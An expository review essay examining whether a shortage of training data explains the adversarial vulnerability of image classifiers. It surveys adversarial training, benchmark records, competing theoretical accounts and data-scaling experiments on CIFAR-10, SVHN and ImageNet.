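# Does a Shortage of Training Data Explain Adversarial Vulnerability?

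## What the data-scarcity explanation claims

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. In image classification, the change can be too small for a person to notice, yet a network that labelled the original photograph correctly mislabels the altered one, often with high confidence. Networks without any protection misclassify almost all such images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers against a standard set of attacks, lists one ordinarily trained network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

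The data-scarcity explanation holds that learning to classify photographs under attack takes far more examples than learning to classify undisturbed ones, and that commonly used datasets are large enough only for the easier task. Its best-known statement is *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues. They proved that, in a simple artificial model of data, the robust task has a much higher sample complexity, meaning that it needs many more training examples to reach a given accuracy. From this and from experiments on real images, they cautiously inferred that the difficulty of training robust classifiers stems "at least partially" from this larger requirement.

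### Attacks, budgets and datasets

An attacker with no limits could swap one picture for another, so every test sets a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. Tests usually measure this change with the ℓ∞ norm, the most that any single pixel value moves. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The conventional budget for the CIFAR-10 dataset is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. For ImageNet, the convention is 4/255.

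CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, or 5,000 per class. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million, some 25 times as many, but they are spread over 1,000 classes, so each has only about 1,300. Which dataset is short of data therefore depends on whether one counts total images or images per class.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest known attack within the budget. Since the attacker may leave an image unaltered, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

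The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L, a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, small on the training images. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, D the source of both, f_θ the network and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation finds the permitted perturbation that most increases the network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it. Each adjustment changes which perturbations increase the loss most, so the training program has to compute new ones at every step.

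Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD moves each value a fixed distance α in that direction, and the projection then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 for each training image, enough to cross the whole permitted range from −8/255 to +8/255. By their count, a training iteration then takes nine times as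 much computation as an ordinary one, which is one reason the amount of data is harder to increase in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

For the final test, most researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that work, without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The resulting accuracy is an upper estimate, because a better attack could lower it. On CIFAR-10, PGD alone, even with 40 steps, gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack, so scores from the two tests are not quite interchangeable.

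### Current records

On 2 April 2026 the top robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board was 73.71%, against 44.04% for the board's entry from 2018. Bartoldson and colleagues hold the record with a network that reaches 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on the real images and 300 million images sampled from a generative model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

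Two higher figures have been reported, but neither clearly replaces it. An add-on called MeanSparse, which blocks small variations in a network's internal signals, raised the same network's score under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the add-on then cut the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without it. The benchmark's maintainers invite such attacks to stop new defences from overfitting to AutoAttack, as they explain in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported the other figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, for a transformer that they trained partly on generated images. The leaderboard does not list that network, so the figure rests on their own test.

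The ImageNet record is less settled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard's models, gives the top entry as 62.12%, for the transformer Swin-L with MeanSparse added, and finds no listed model newer than 2024. But *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) gives 58.92% for the same network. Another adapted attack would explain the difference. The plain Swin-L that led the leaderboard in mid-2024 scored 59.56%, according to *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), so the apparent gain from MeanSparse would end just below the starting point, as on CIFAR-10. The record is probably best given as about 60%. Outside the leaderboard, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, for a network with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images from the web.

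The leaderboard's "extra data" column is of little use for judging the data-scarcity explanation because it leaves out generated images. It lists the CIFAR-10 record holder, which was trained on 300 million generated images, as a model without extra data. On ImageNet, Bunzel finds that 29 of the 30 listed models used no additional training data, so that leaderboard contains almost no evidence about the effect of more images.

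### Two claims under one name

Someone who says that robust networks need more data may mean either of two things.

The data-scarcity explanation makes two claims. The first is that networks trained only on unaltered images are vulnerable because they trained on too few of them. If this fully explained their vulnerability, ordinary training would produce robust networks once the dataset grew large enough, and adversarial training would be a stopgap. The second is that adversarially trained networks still fall short because they also had too few images.

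The 2018 entry on the leaderboard limits what the claim about ordinary training can explain. That network used the same 50,000 images as its ordinarily trained counterparts and a similar architecture, but it reached 44.04% robust accuracy, while the comparison network has 0.0%. A larger dataset might also have helped, but changing the training objective greatly improved robustness without one.

There is also reason to doubt that more ordinary data would be enough. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a network can perform very well on ordinary images and still have adversarial examples, as long as these make up a tiny share of the images the data source would produce. An ordinary training set therefore contains almost none of them, and neither would one ten times as large. The network's behaviour on them then depends on how it extrapolates. More data could help it extrapolate well, but the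 ordinary training objective does not require it to.

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues supports one of the two claims more than the other. It proves that, for their artificial data, no learning method can produce a robust classifier from fewer than a certain number of examples. It does not by itself establish that any particular method, including ordinary training, produces a robust classifier above that number.

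The claim about adversarial training first became persuasive through an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, who trained a wide residual network (a standard type of convolutional network) against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. The network learned to classify essentially all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test. The CIFAR-10 network's robustness on its 50,000 training images had not carried over to new ones, and the usual remedy for that is more training images. Schmidt and colleagues concluded only that the dataset "may not be large enough" to train such a network robustly.

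Confusing the two claims leads to bad inferences. Training on hundreds of millions of generated images raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which supports the claim about adversarial training. This result has no bearing on ordinary training, because every one of those images was perturbed by an attack before the network trained on it. A very large, ordinarily trained network that a tiny perturbation can fool is evidence against the claim about ordinary training, but it has no bearing on the claim about adversarial training.

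### Where robust error comes from

Even the narrower claim covers only part of the error. Suppose an adversarially trained network misclassifies a share E of attacked test images. That share splits into four terms:

$$E = V + T + G + M$$

- V is invalid error: misclassified test images on which the attack has really changed the class, so that a person would no longer give the original label. The other three terms leave such images out.
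- T is robust training error, the share of its own training images that the network misclassifies under attack.
- G is the robust generalization gap: how much higher the error is on fresh images from the same source as the training set.
- M is mismatch, the further error that appears because the test images come from a different source than the training images, as when a network trains on generated pictures or on web photographs and then faces the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test set.

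In published results, the robust generalization gap usually means robust test error minus robust training error, which includes both G and M whenever the sources differ.

More images from the same source can shrink only G. They don't reduce V, because the "correct" answer on an invalid image is wrong by human standards, and a network that gave it would be exploiting some trace of the original image. V can even grow as networks improve. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations fool people more easily when the network under attack is robust. In their own study, they judged that 727 of the record network's 2,629 errors were on invalid images. V therefore accounts for about 7.3 of its 26.3 points of error, and the other terms account for the remaining 19.

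A bigger network, longer training or a different loss function can reduce robust training error. For a fixed network, more images normally raise it, because the network has more cases to fit. More data therefore narrows the generalization gap by raising training error as well as lowering test error. The 2018 network had almost no training error and 53% test error. With unlimited images, the two would meet somewhere between those values, possibly well above zero. The measured gap is the most that extra data could cut from test error for that network and training recipe, and the actual cut would probably be smaller. In practice, researchers enlarge the network along with the dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues find it most efficient to grow both at about the same rate when the generated images are good. A higher score therefore cannot be attributed to data alone.

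The mismatch M depends on the quality of the additional images, so adding more from a poor generator does not reduce it. Researchers measure that quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is how far a set of generated images is from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The generators that Bartoldson and colleagues compared had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, and the better ones gave lower loss for the same computation.

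### Choosing a ceiling

To ask how much of the vulnerability a data shortage explains, one needs a measure of the vulnerability. The robustness deficit is the distance from a model's robust accuracy to a stated ceiling. With 100% as the ceiling, the CIFAR-10 record leaves a deficit of 26.29 points. Against the human ceiling, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 90.46% from a small test on members of their own team, the deficit is 16.75 points. (That ceiling lies further below 100% than the 7.3 points of invalid error because people also miss some images that remain recognisable.)

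Measuring the deficit from the human ceiling instead of from 100% shrinks it by more than a third. It also makes additional data look more valuable. If more images raised the record by five points, they would close 30% of the deficit from the human ceiling but only 19% of the deficit from 100%. The 100% ceiling suits a security engineer who needs the original label back, while the human ceiling is better for asking whether networks lack something that people have.

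### Four objections

Critics raise four objections to different parts of the data-scarcity explanation. Very large models remain vulnerable, including some trained on a billion or more images. People seem to learn visual categories from far fewer examples than networks need, yet small perturbations rarely mislead them. Robust training error often stays well above zero, and more images cannot remove it. Finally, extra data brings diminishing returns. The curves Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

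## Theorems on sample size and on rival causes

### Two overlapping clouds

Schmidt and colleagues proved their main theorem for data much simpler than photographs. Each example is a list of d numbers, equal to its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two classes have means θ and −θ, and the coordinates of θ are about 1 in size. A learning algorithm has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

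The noise σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, so when d is large a single coordinate carries almost no information about the class. The d coordinates together are still informative, and one training example is enough to build a classifier that uses them all. The classifier multiplies that example by its label, uses the result as a list of weights, and classifies a new example by the sign of the weighted sum of its coordinates. The class mean, present in both examples, contributes about d to that sum. The noise contributes an error of order σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d if the constant in σ is small. This classifier errs on at most 1% of undisturbed examples.

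An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε also profits from adding up small effects. Suppose that an algorithm averages n examples, each multiplied by its label, and scales the result to length 1. The average still contains noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate, so the class mean adds only about √d/√(1+σ²/n) to the score of a new example. The attacker can subtract up to ε√d. For small ε, the classifier survives if

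$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}} > \varepsilon\sqrt d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The number of examples therefore has to grow with the square root of the dimension, whereas ordinary learning takes one example at any d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm needs fewer training examples than averaging does, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the number of examples n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm, whatever its model or computing power, has an average robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. That is almost one half, the error of a classifier that gives every example the same label.

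1. Draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their average shrunk towards zero, because a few noisy examples justify only a weak conclusion.
2. Given those examples, a new member of class +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on the estimate. A new member of class −1 comes from an identical cloud centred on the estimate's negative.
3. The attacker subtracts the estimate from every +1 example and adds it to every −1 example. Both clouds now have their centre at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.
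4. The budget permits this as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. A typical coordinate has size √(n/(σ²+n)), which is tiny while n is far below σ². The largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), hence the logarithm in the bound.

The attacker can thus cancel what the examples reveal about the mean, because uncertainty about the mean keeps that amount small. A single perturbation per class works against every algorithm, which fits the observation that adversarial images made for one network often fool another.

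### The formula at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d is 3,072. Its square root is 55.4 and its natural logarithm is 8.0. The formula puts the required number of examples between one constant times 6.9ε² and another constant times 55.4ε².

The main theorems leave both constants unspecified, but the appendix gives values for the artificial data. The constant in the upper bound is 64, for noise no greater than d^¼/32. For data with the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 222 examples are therefore enough at ε = ¼, the largest budget the upper bound covers. The lower bound applies when n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), which is less than one example at this dimension, so it rules out no sample size. Even with σ as high as d^¼, this threshold does not reach one example at ε = ¼ until d is nearly four million. The lower bound is therefore informative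 only about how the required sample size grows with d.

The budgets are also on different scales, since ε in the theorem is relative to class means of about 1 per coordinate, while the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is relative to the range of pixel values. In the theorem, one example suffices for robust learning when ε is at most 0.034. Putting 0.031 straight into the formula would therefore imply that one labelled photograph is enough to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, which nobody believes. A meaningful count would have to use the separation and noise of real image classes, which are not two spherical Gaussians.

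The theorem implies less about photographs. Any harder problem that contains the Gaussian one as a special case inherits its lower bound, so no general method can guarantee robustness from as few examples as ordinary learning needs. That refutes the assumption, common before 2018, that a dataset big enough for clean accuracy must also be big enough for robust accuracy. But whether photographs behave like the hard case is an empirical question, and Schmidt and colleagues name two ways they might not. The noise in real images could be much smaller. Or an algorithm could succeed on the θ that describes real images while failing on most others, because its designers had built in the right assumptions. The theorem does not rule out such an algorithm, because it averages over a randomly drawn θ. Convolutional networks already contain some assumptions of this kind.

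### Binary data, where robustness is free

The same researchers built a second artificial dataset in which the need for extra training data disappears. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white drawing. One class has a template of d such values, and the other has the opposite template. In each example, a coordinate matches its class template with probability ½ + τ, where τ shrinks in proportion to d^−¼. As before, each coordinate is weak evidence, and one training example is enough to reach 1% ordinary error.

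Here, as in the Gaussian case, linear classifiers need about √d examples to become robust, and they can do so only for budgets of about τ. Once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it learns from. Each coordinate is +1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign, and replacing each coordinate by its sign restores the original example. With that step added before it, the classifier learned from a single example has at most 1% robust error for every ε below 1.

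The two artificial datasets are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense, so the ease of ordinary learning doesn't indicate how much data is needed for robustness. The binary case also shows that changing the model can eliminate the need for extra data, if the change removes the perturbation and keeps the image. Thresholding helps on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but not on CIFAR-10. Colour photographs use the whole range of pixel values, so a shift of eight levels turns one ordinary value into another, and a threshold can't recover the original.

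### Enough data but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubted that a lack of data is the obstacle. They set out four mutually exclusive possibilities: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

Their argument against a data shortage assumes that the data source is one of N possible sources, each of which has a robust classifier. A learner can test all N classifiers on the training examples under attack and keep the one with the lowest error. The chance that a bad classifier has a low error on them falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with log N. The Gaussian problem amounts to a choice among about 2^d possible means, so a number of examples proportional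 to d is enough.

The bound rules out a need for exponentially many examples, but it doesn't show that existing datasets are large enough. If a neural-network generator describes each class, log N becomes roughly the number of weights in the generator. Image generators can have tens of millions of weights, so 50,000 images could still be far too few under such a bound. The search would also have to go through 2^3,072 candidates for an image of CIFAR-10 size.

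The impossibility of that search leads to their main theorem, which concerns computation. They constructed a classification task with three properties:

- A simple linear rule, learned quickly from a moderate number of examples, classifies undisturbed examples well.
- A classifier that withstands large perturbations exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it.
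- No efficient algorithm of a very broad type can find a classifier that withstands even small perturbations.

These algorithms use the data only through averages, such as the average gradient over many examples. They include stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. To defeat them, the construction places two well-separated clusters in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The clusters match many of the Gaussian's statistical moments, so averages barely differ from those of plain noise unless they are taken along the right directions. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages, even if each one is exponentially precise.

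*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes the restriction to algorithms that use only averages over the data. It constructs a task for which some classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the examples themselves, but finding such a classifier is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

If photographs were like these tasks, efficient algorithms would do no better than chance under attack. More images would not help without exponentially more computation, and a bigger network trained in the same way would not help either. But adversarial training reaches 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, so the strong version of the hardness account fails for photographs. A weaker version, in which limited computation explains only the last part of the robustness gap, is harder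 to rule out, and no theorem addresses it.

### Networks that are too small

A third account blames the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot react violently to a small perturbation. Their theorem applies to any function f with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Ignoring logarithms and a factor for the closeness of the fit,

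$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The theorem assumes that the data satisfies isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres that makes every smooth function nearly constant over most of the space. Under this assumption, the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n partly random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

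Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks and called the comparison highly speculative. In earlier MNIST experiments by Madry and co-authors, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. MNIST has 60,000 images, so if they vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, nd is one to ten million, the right order of magnitude. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million images and assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

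The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would bring nd down to some 560 million, a size that robust networks had already reached. (They warn that tightly packed data can behave as if it had more dimensions than such estimates suggest.)

A more serious limitation is that the Lipschitz constant measures only the steepest slope anywhere. As Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge, a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average, so a large constant does not show that most images have an adversarial example nearby. The law also covers only functions that fit their training data below the noise level, so it does not apply if training stops before that point.

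The law complicates the data-scarcity explanation because, with p fixed, a larger n raises the minimum slope of any function that fits all the data. Additional images would then make a network of constant size either more sensitive or less accurate on its training set. They could still improve robust test accuracy, because the law concerns training error and slope. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between these and robust generalization as an open problem.

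Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) later dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For arbitrary data in a bounded space, they proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) and another of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. The second bound is practically constant for photographs at full pixel dimension, since at d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.007 for a billion.

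*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the open problem directly. If a smooth function has fitted the noise in its training labels, its training loss stays low under attack, because a small perturbation barely changes it. Its loss on new examples cannot fall below the noise, so there must be a robust generalization gap. From this the paper derives lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). When the analysis covers only functions with small robust loss, the bound depends on the perturbation radius and the number of examples, but not directly on the number of parameters. Model size enters only with an extra assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. The paper has no experiments, and its bound is informative only when the excess fit outweighs a term proportional to n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d)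 is 0.996, so the bound is uninformative at the scale of images unless the unspecified constant multiplying it is small.

In 2022, Binghui Li and co-authors gave a different argument, about the size a network needs to express a robust classifier. Even when classes are well separated and a linear rule can divide them, there are distributions on which a moderately large network can fit its training set robustly but still has a substantial robust error on new data. Removing that error takes a network whose size is exponential in the dimension of the data, or in its intrinsic dimension if the data lies on a lower-dimensional surface. A network trained on such a distribution would show the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 network of 2018, with almost no robust error on its training set and a large one on test data. Schmidt and colleagues would recommend more images, but on Li's account no number of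 images would be enough for a network of that size. The gap between training and test error that made the data-scarcity explanation persuasive therefore does not favour it over Li's.

### Unavoidable error and unused room

Some theorems imply adversarial vulnerability regardless of the training data or the network. In 2018 Fawzi and co-authors considered images that a smooth generator produces from a list of independent Gaussian numbers. If a region of a Gaussian space holds half the probability, about 98% of the probability lies inside it or within a distance of 2 from it, whatever the number of dimensions. Any division into two equally common classes therefore leaves most points within 2 of the other class. This is a short distance in a high-dimensional space, where a typical point is far from the origin. If the generator magnifies distances by at most L, a change of about 2L is enough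 to move most images into the other class.

Training data plays no part in this argument, which implies that neither more images nor a larger network would help. Schmidt and colleagues object that the bound would apply equally to people, who recognise most adversarial images without trouble. Bubeck and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that L is very large for real images, which would make the unavoidable perturbations large too. Such a theorem may well describe the errors that remain at large perturbation budgets, where people also fail, but it does not explain why networks misclassify images that people recognise.

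Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors argued in 2020 that a robust classifier is possible on current datasets. They found that images from different classes are more than twice the usual attack budget apart, so some function classifies them all correctly and changes slowly enough to resist attacks. One can construct such a function by placing a smooth bump of the correct sign on every training image. Bubeck and Sellke use this method to show that their law is nearly optimal. The function is robust on the training set, but it is zero outside the bumps and so cannot classify images there.

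Because of that weakness, separation shows that robustness is possible on these images but does not rule out a shortage of data. The Gaussian clouds are also well separated in this sense. Two examples from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 2 in some coordinate, four times the gap that a budget of ¼ requires, yet the number of examples needed for robust learning still grows with d. Yang and co-authors attribute the remaining error to training methods that do not keep the function smooth near the data or do not generalise well enough, and more images are one way to improve generalisation.

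Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, offered a reason why networks don't use the available room. Most of the space of possible images contains no training data, and a network with many redundant parameters can draw its boundary through the empty parts in many ways without losing clean accuracy. They generated unlabelled points by adding noise to the training images and penalised steep changes around those points. The noise helped almost as much as unlabelled images from other datasets or synthesis algorithms. These experiments used small datasets and don't prove a theorem, but they suggest that additional images help partly by covering the space around the existing ones.

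### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

In 2019 Ilyas and co-authors proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns in images that correlate with the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks use these patterns, which people do not notice, because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label.

The main evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They imperceptibly perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The new network still reached 33.4% when the wrong label was always the next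 class in the list, so that relying on the visible content would systematically give the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

The Gaussian clouds can illustrate this account. If some coordinates of θ were smaller than ε, they would help to classify undisturbed examples, but an attacker could reverse them however precisely the algorithm had estimated them. The best robust classifier would therefore ignore them. More data would improve the estimate of the stable coordinates but would not make the fragile ones stable. Under ordinary training, a larger dataset would only teach the fragile patterns more reliably. More data could still help under adversarial training, which no longer rewards those patterns.

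Crawford and colleagues think that fragile patterns explain only some attacks. They call the others "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained network. To separate the two, they trained four more networks from different random starting points and checked how much each successful attack changed the four networks' joint prediction. They expected an attack that changed a real pattern to affect all the networks, and one that exploited a blind spot to affect only the network under attack.

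For an ordinarily trained network, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 changed the joint prediction by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, the share was 0.2% for the ordinary network and 36.6% for an adversarially trained one. At that budget, then, attacks on ordinary networks rely almost entirely on patterns that separately trained networks share, while more than a third of successful attacks on the robust network exploit patterns specific to that network.

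Additional data seems more likely to reduce those quirks, because better-constrained networks should differ less from one another. This is an inference, however, and the measure is flawed for this purpose because all the networks learned from the same 50,000 images. If that sample contained a misleading coincidence, all of them could learn it, and the measure would count it as a real pattern even though a larger sample would have removed it.

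### What each account implies for growth in data and in models

The table assumes adversarial training with a fixed recipe. Several entries are inferences from the theorems, not predictions the researchers made. The clearest test is to enlarge the training set while keeping the network the same size, because the sample-size account implies a steady gain in robust test accuracy and several rival accounts imply little or no gain.

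| Account | Training set grows, model does not | Model grows, training set does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, Schmidt and colleagues | Robust test accuracy rises and the generalization gap narrows | No gain once the model can represent a robust classifier |
| Computational hardness, Bubeck and colleagues | No gain without exponentially more computation | No gain |
| Law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke | Fitting every image requires a steeper function, or training error rises | A smooth fit becomes possible, up to about nd parameters |
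| Overfitting and smoothness, More and colleagues | The minimum slope of an overfitted function rises, very slowly at image dimensions | No direct effect |
| Expressive power, Li and co-authors | Robust test error stays above a floor | The floor drops only at exponential size, and enough data is still necessary |
| Unavoidable limits, Fawzi and co-authors | No gain beyond the limit | No gain beyond the limit |
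| Well-separated classes, Yang and co-authors | Gains if training keeps the function smooth | No gain needed in principle, because a robust function already exists |
| Fragile patterns, Ilyas and co-authors | Better estimates of stable patterns, while fragile ones remain fragile | More patterns of both kinds become learnable |

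## Experiments that vary the number of training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so nobody could simply train the same network on ten times as many. Researchers began by going the other way, with fractions of a dataset. Later they added photographs from the web, and then images sampled from generative models. The results are easier to compare after converting each one to a gain per tenfold increase in data:

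$$g=\frac{A_2-A_1}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}$$

Here A₁ and A₂ are the robust accuracies that a network reaches with N₁ and N₂ training images, and g is the gain in robust accuracy per tenfold increase in images. In these experiments, g drops from about 24 points for training sets of fewer than 50,000 images to about half a point for sets of tens of millions.

### Fractions of a dataset

Besides proving their theorem, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, about twelve times as many as CIFAR-10. The subsets were random and balanced by class, and each contained all the smaller ones. For every subset, the researchers trained convolutional networks against PGD at several budgets, attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result.

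On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching it without an attack. Only SVHN had enough images for the accuracy curves to level off, and there ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

A random subset resembles the test images as closely as the full dataset does, so quantity was the only property of the data that changed. Few later experiments isolate quantity as well. However, the curves cannot extend beyond the size of the full dataset. On CIFAR-10 the network was also small, with at most 64 filters per layer.

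Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the steep part of the curve. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best purely supervised training reached 32.5% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 labelled images raised accuracy to 55.5%, a gain of 23 points for a ninefold increase in data, or 24 points per tenfold increase. On SVHN, with a smaller perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), going from 1,000 images to 61,000 raised accuracy from 66.0% to 86.2%, or 11 points per tenfold increase.

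### Half a million photographs from the web

Uesato and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the additional images need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently asked the same question in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Both groups started from the two Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, a setting where the additional examples need no labels.

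The proof by Carmon and colleagues uses a procedure called self-training. It first trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, which are enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. This classifier guesses a label for each unlabelled example, and the procedure averages these examples, each multiplied by its guessed label. Wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones, but in the proof at least a sixth of the class mean remains in the average. The noise shrinks as examples are added, so the average's direction gets closer to that of the class mean. Robustness still requires about √d examples, but nearly all of them can be unlabelled.

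The proof also covers a pool in which only a fraction α of the examples is relevant to the task. The pool then has to be 1/α² times as large, or four times as large if half the examples are irrelevant.

Carmon and colleagues took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. They then selected the 50,000 images per class about which a trained classifier was most confident. This classifier had eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these". An ordinary network with 96.0% clean accuracy labelled the selected images.

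They then trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and about 36 million parameters, on the 550,000 images. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction between an image and its attacked version. The trained network reached 62.5% robust accuracy against a PGD attack tuned to it.

The gain attributed to the extra data depends on the baseline. It is 5.1 points over a network that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet and 7.1 over the published TRADES network, which is slightly larger. Carmon and colleagues also trained their own architecture on only the 50,000 original images, stopping when robust accuracy on validation images peaked, and got 54.1%. The gain over this network, which has the same architecture, is 8.4 points, or 8.1 points per tenfold increase in training images.

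Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was 0%. This is direct evidence against the claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable merely because they trained on too few images, at least for training sets up to eleven times the usual size.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test because it comes with 531,000 additional images that have true labels. Carmon and colleagues hid those labels and added the images to the core training set of 73,000. Robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels raised it only to 86.4%. The 10.7-point gain is equivalent to 11.7 points per tenfold increase in training images. The accuracy they could prove against every attack within a small distance, a stricter measure, rose by between 4 and 5 points.

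To see how the benefit depends on quantity, the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with nested subsets of the 500,000 web images. About half of the gain came from the first 100,000. Because every training set also included the 50,000 original images, the total grew threefold for the first half of the gain and 3.7-fold for the second. The gain per tenfold increase in data therefore fell only from about 7 points to about 6. With 40,000 web images the network did worse than the baseline, probably because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings. They declined to extrapolate, but guessed that with their computing budget the benefit would level off at around 500,000 images.

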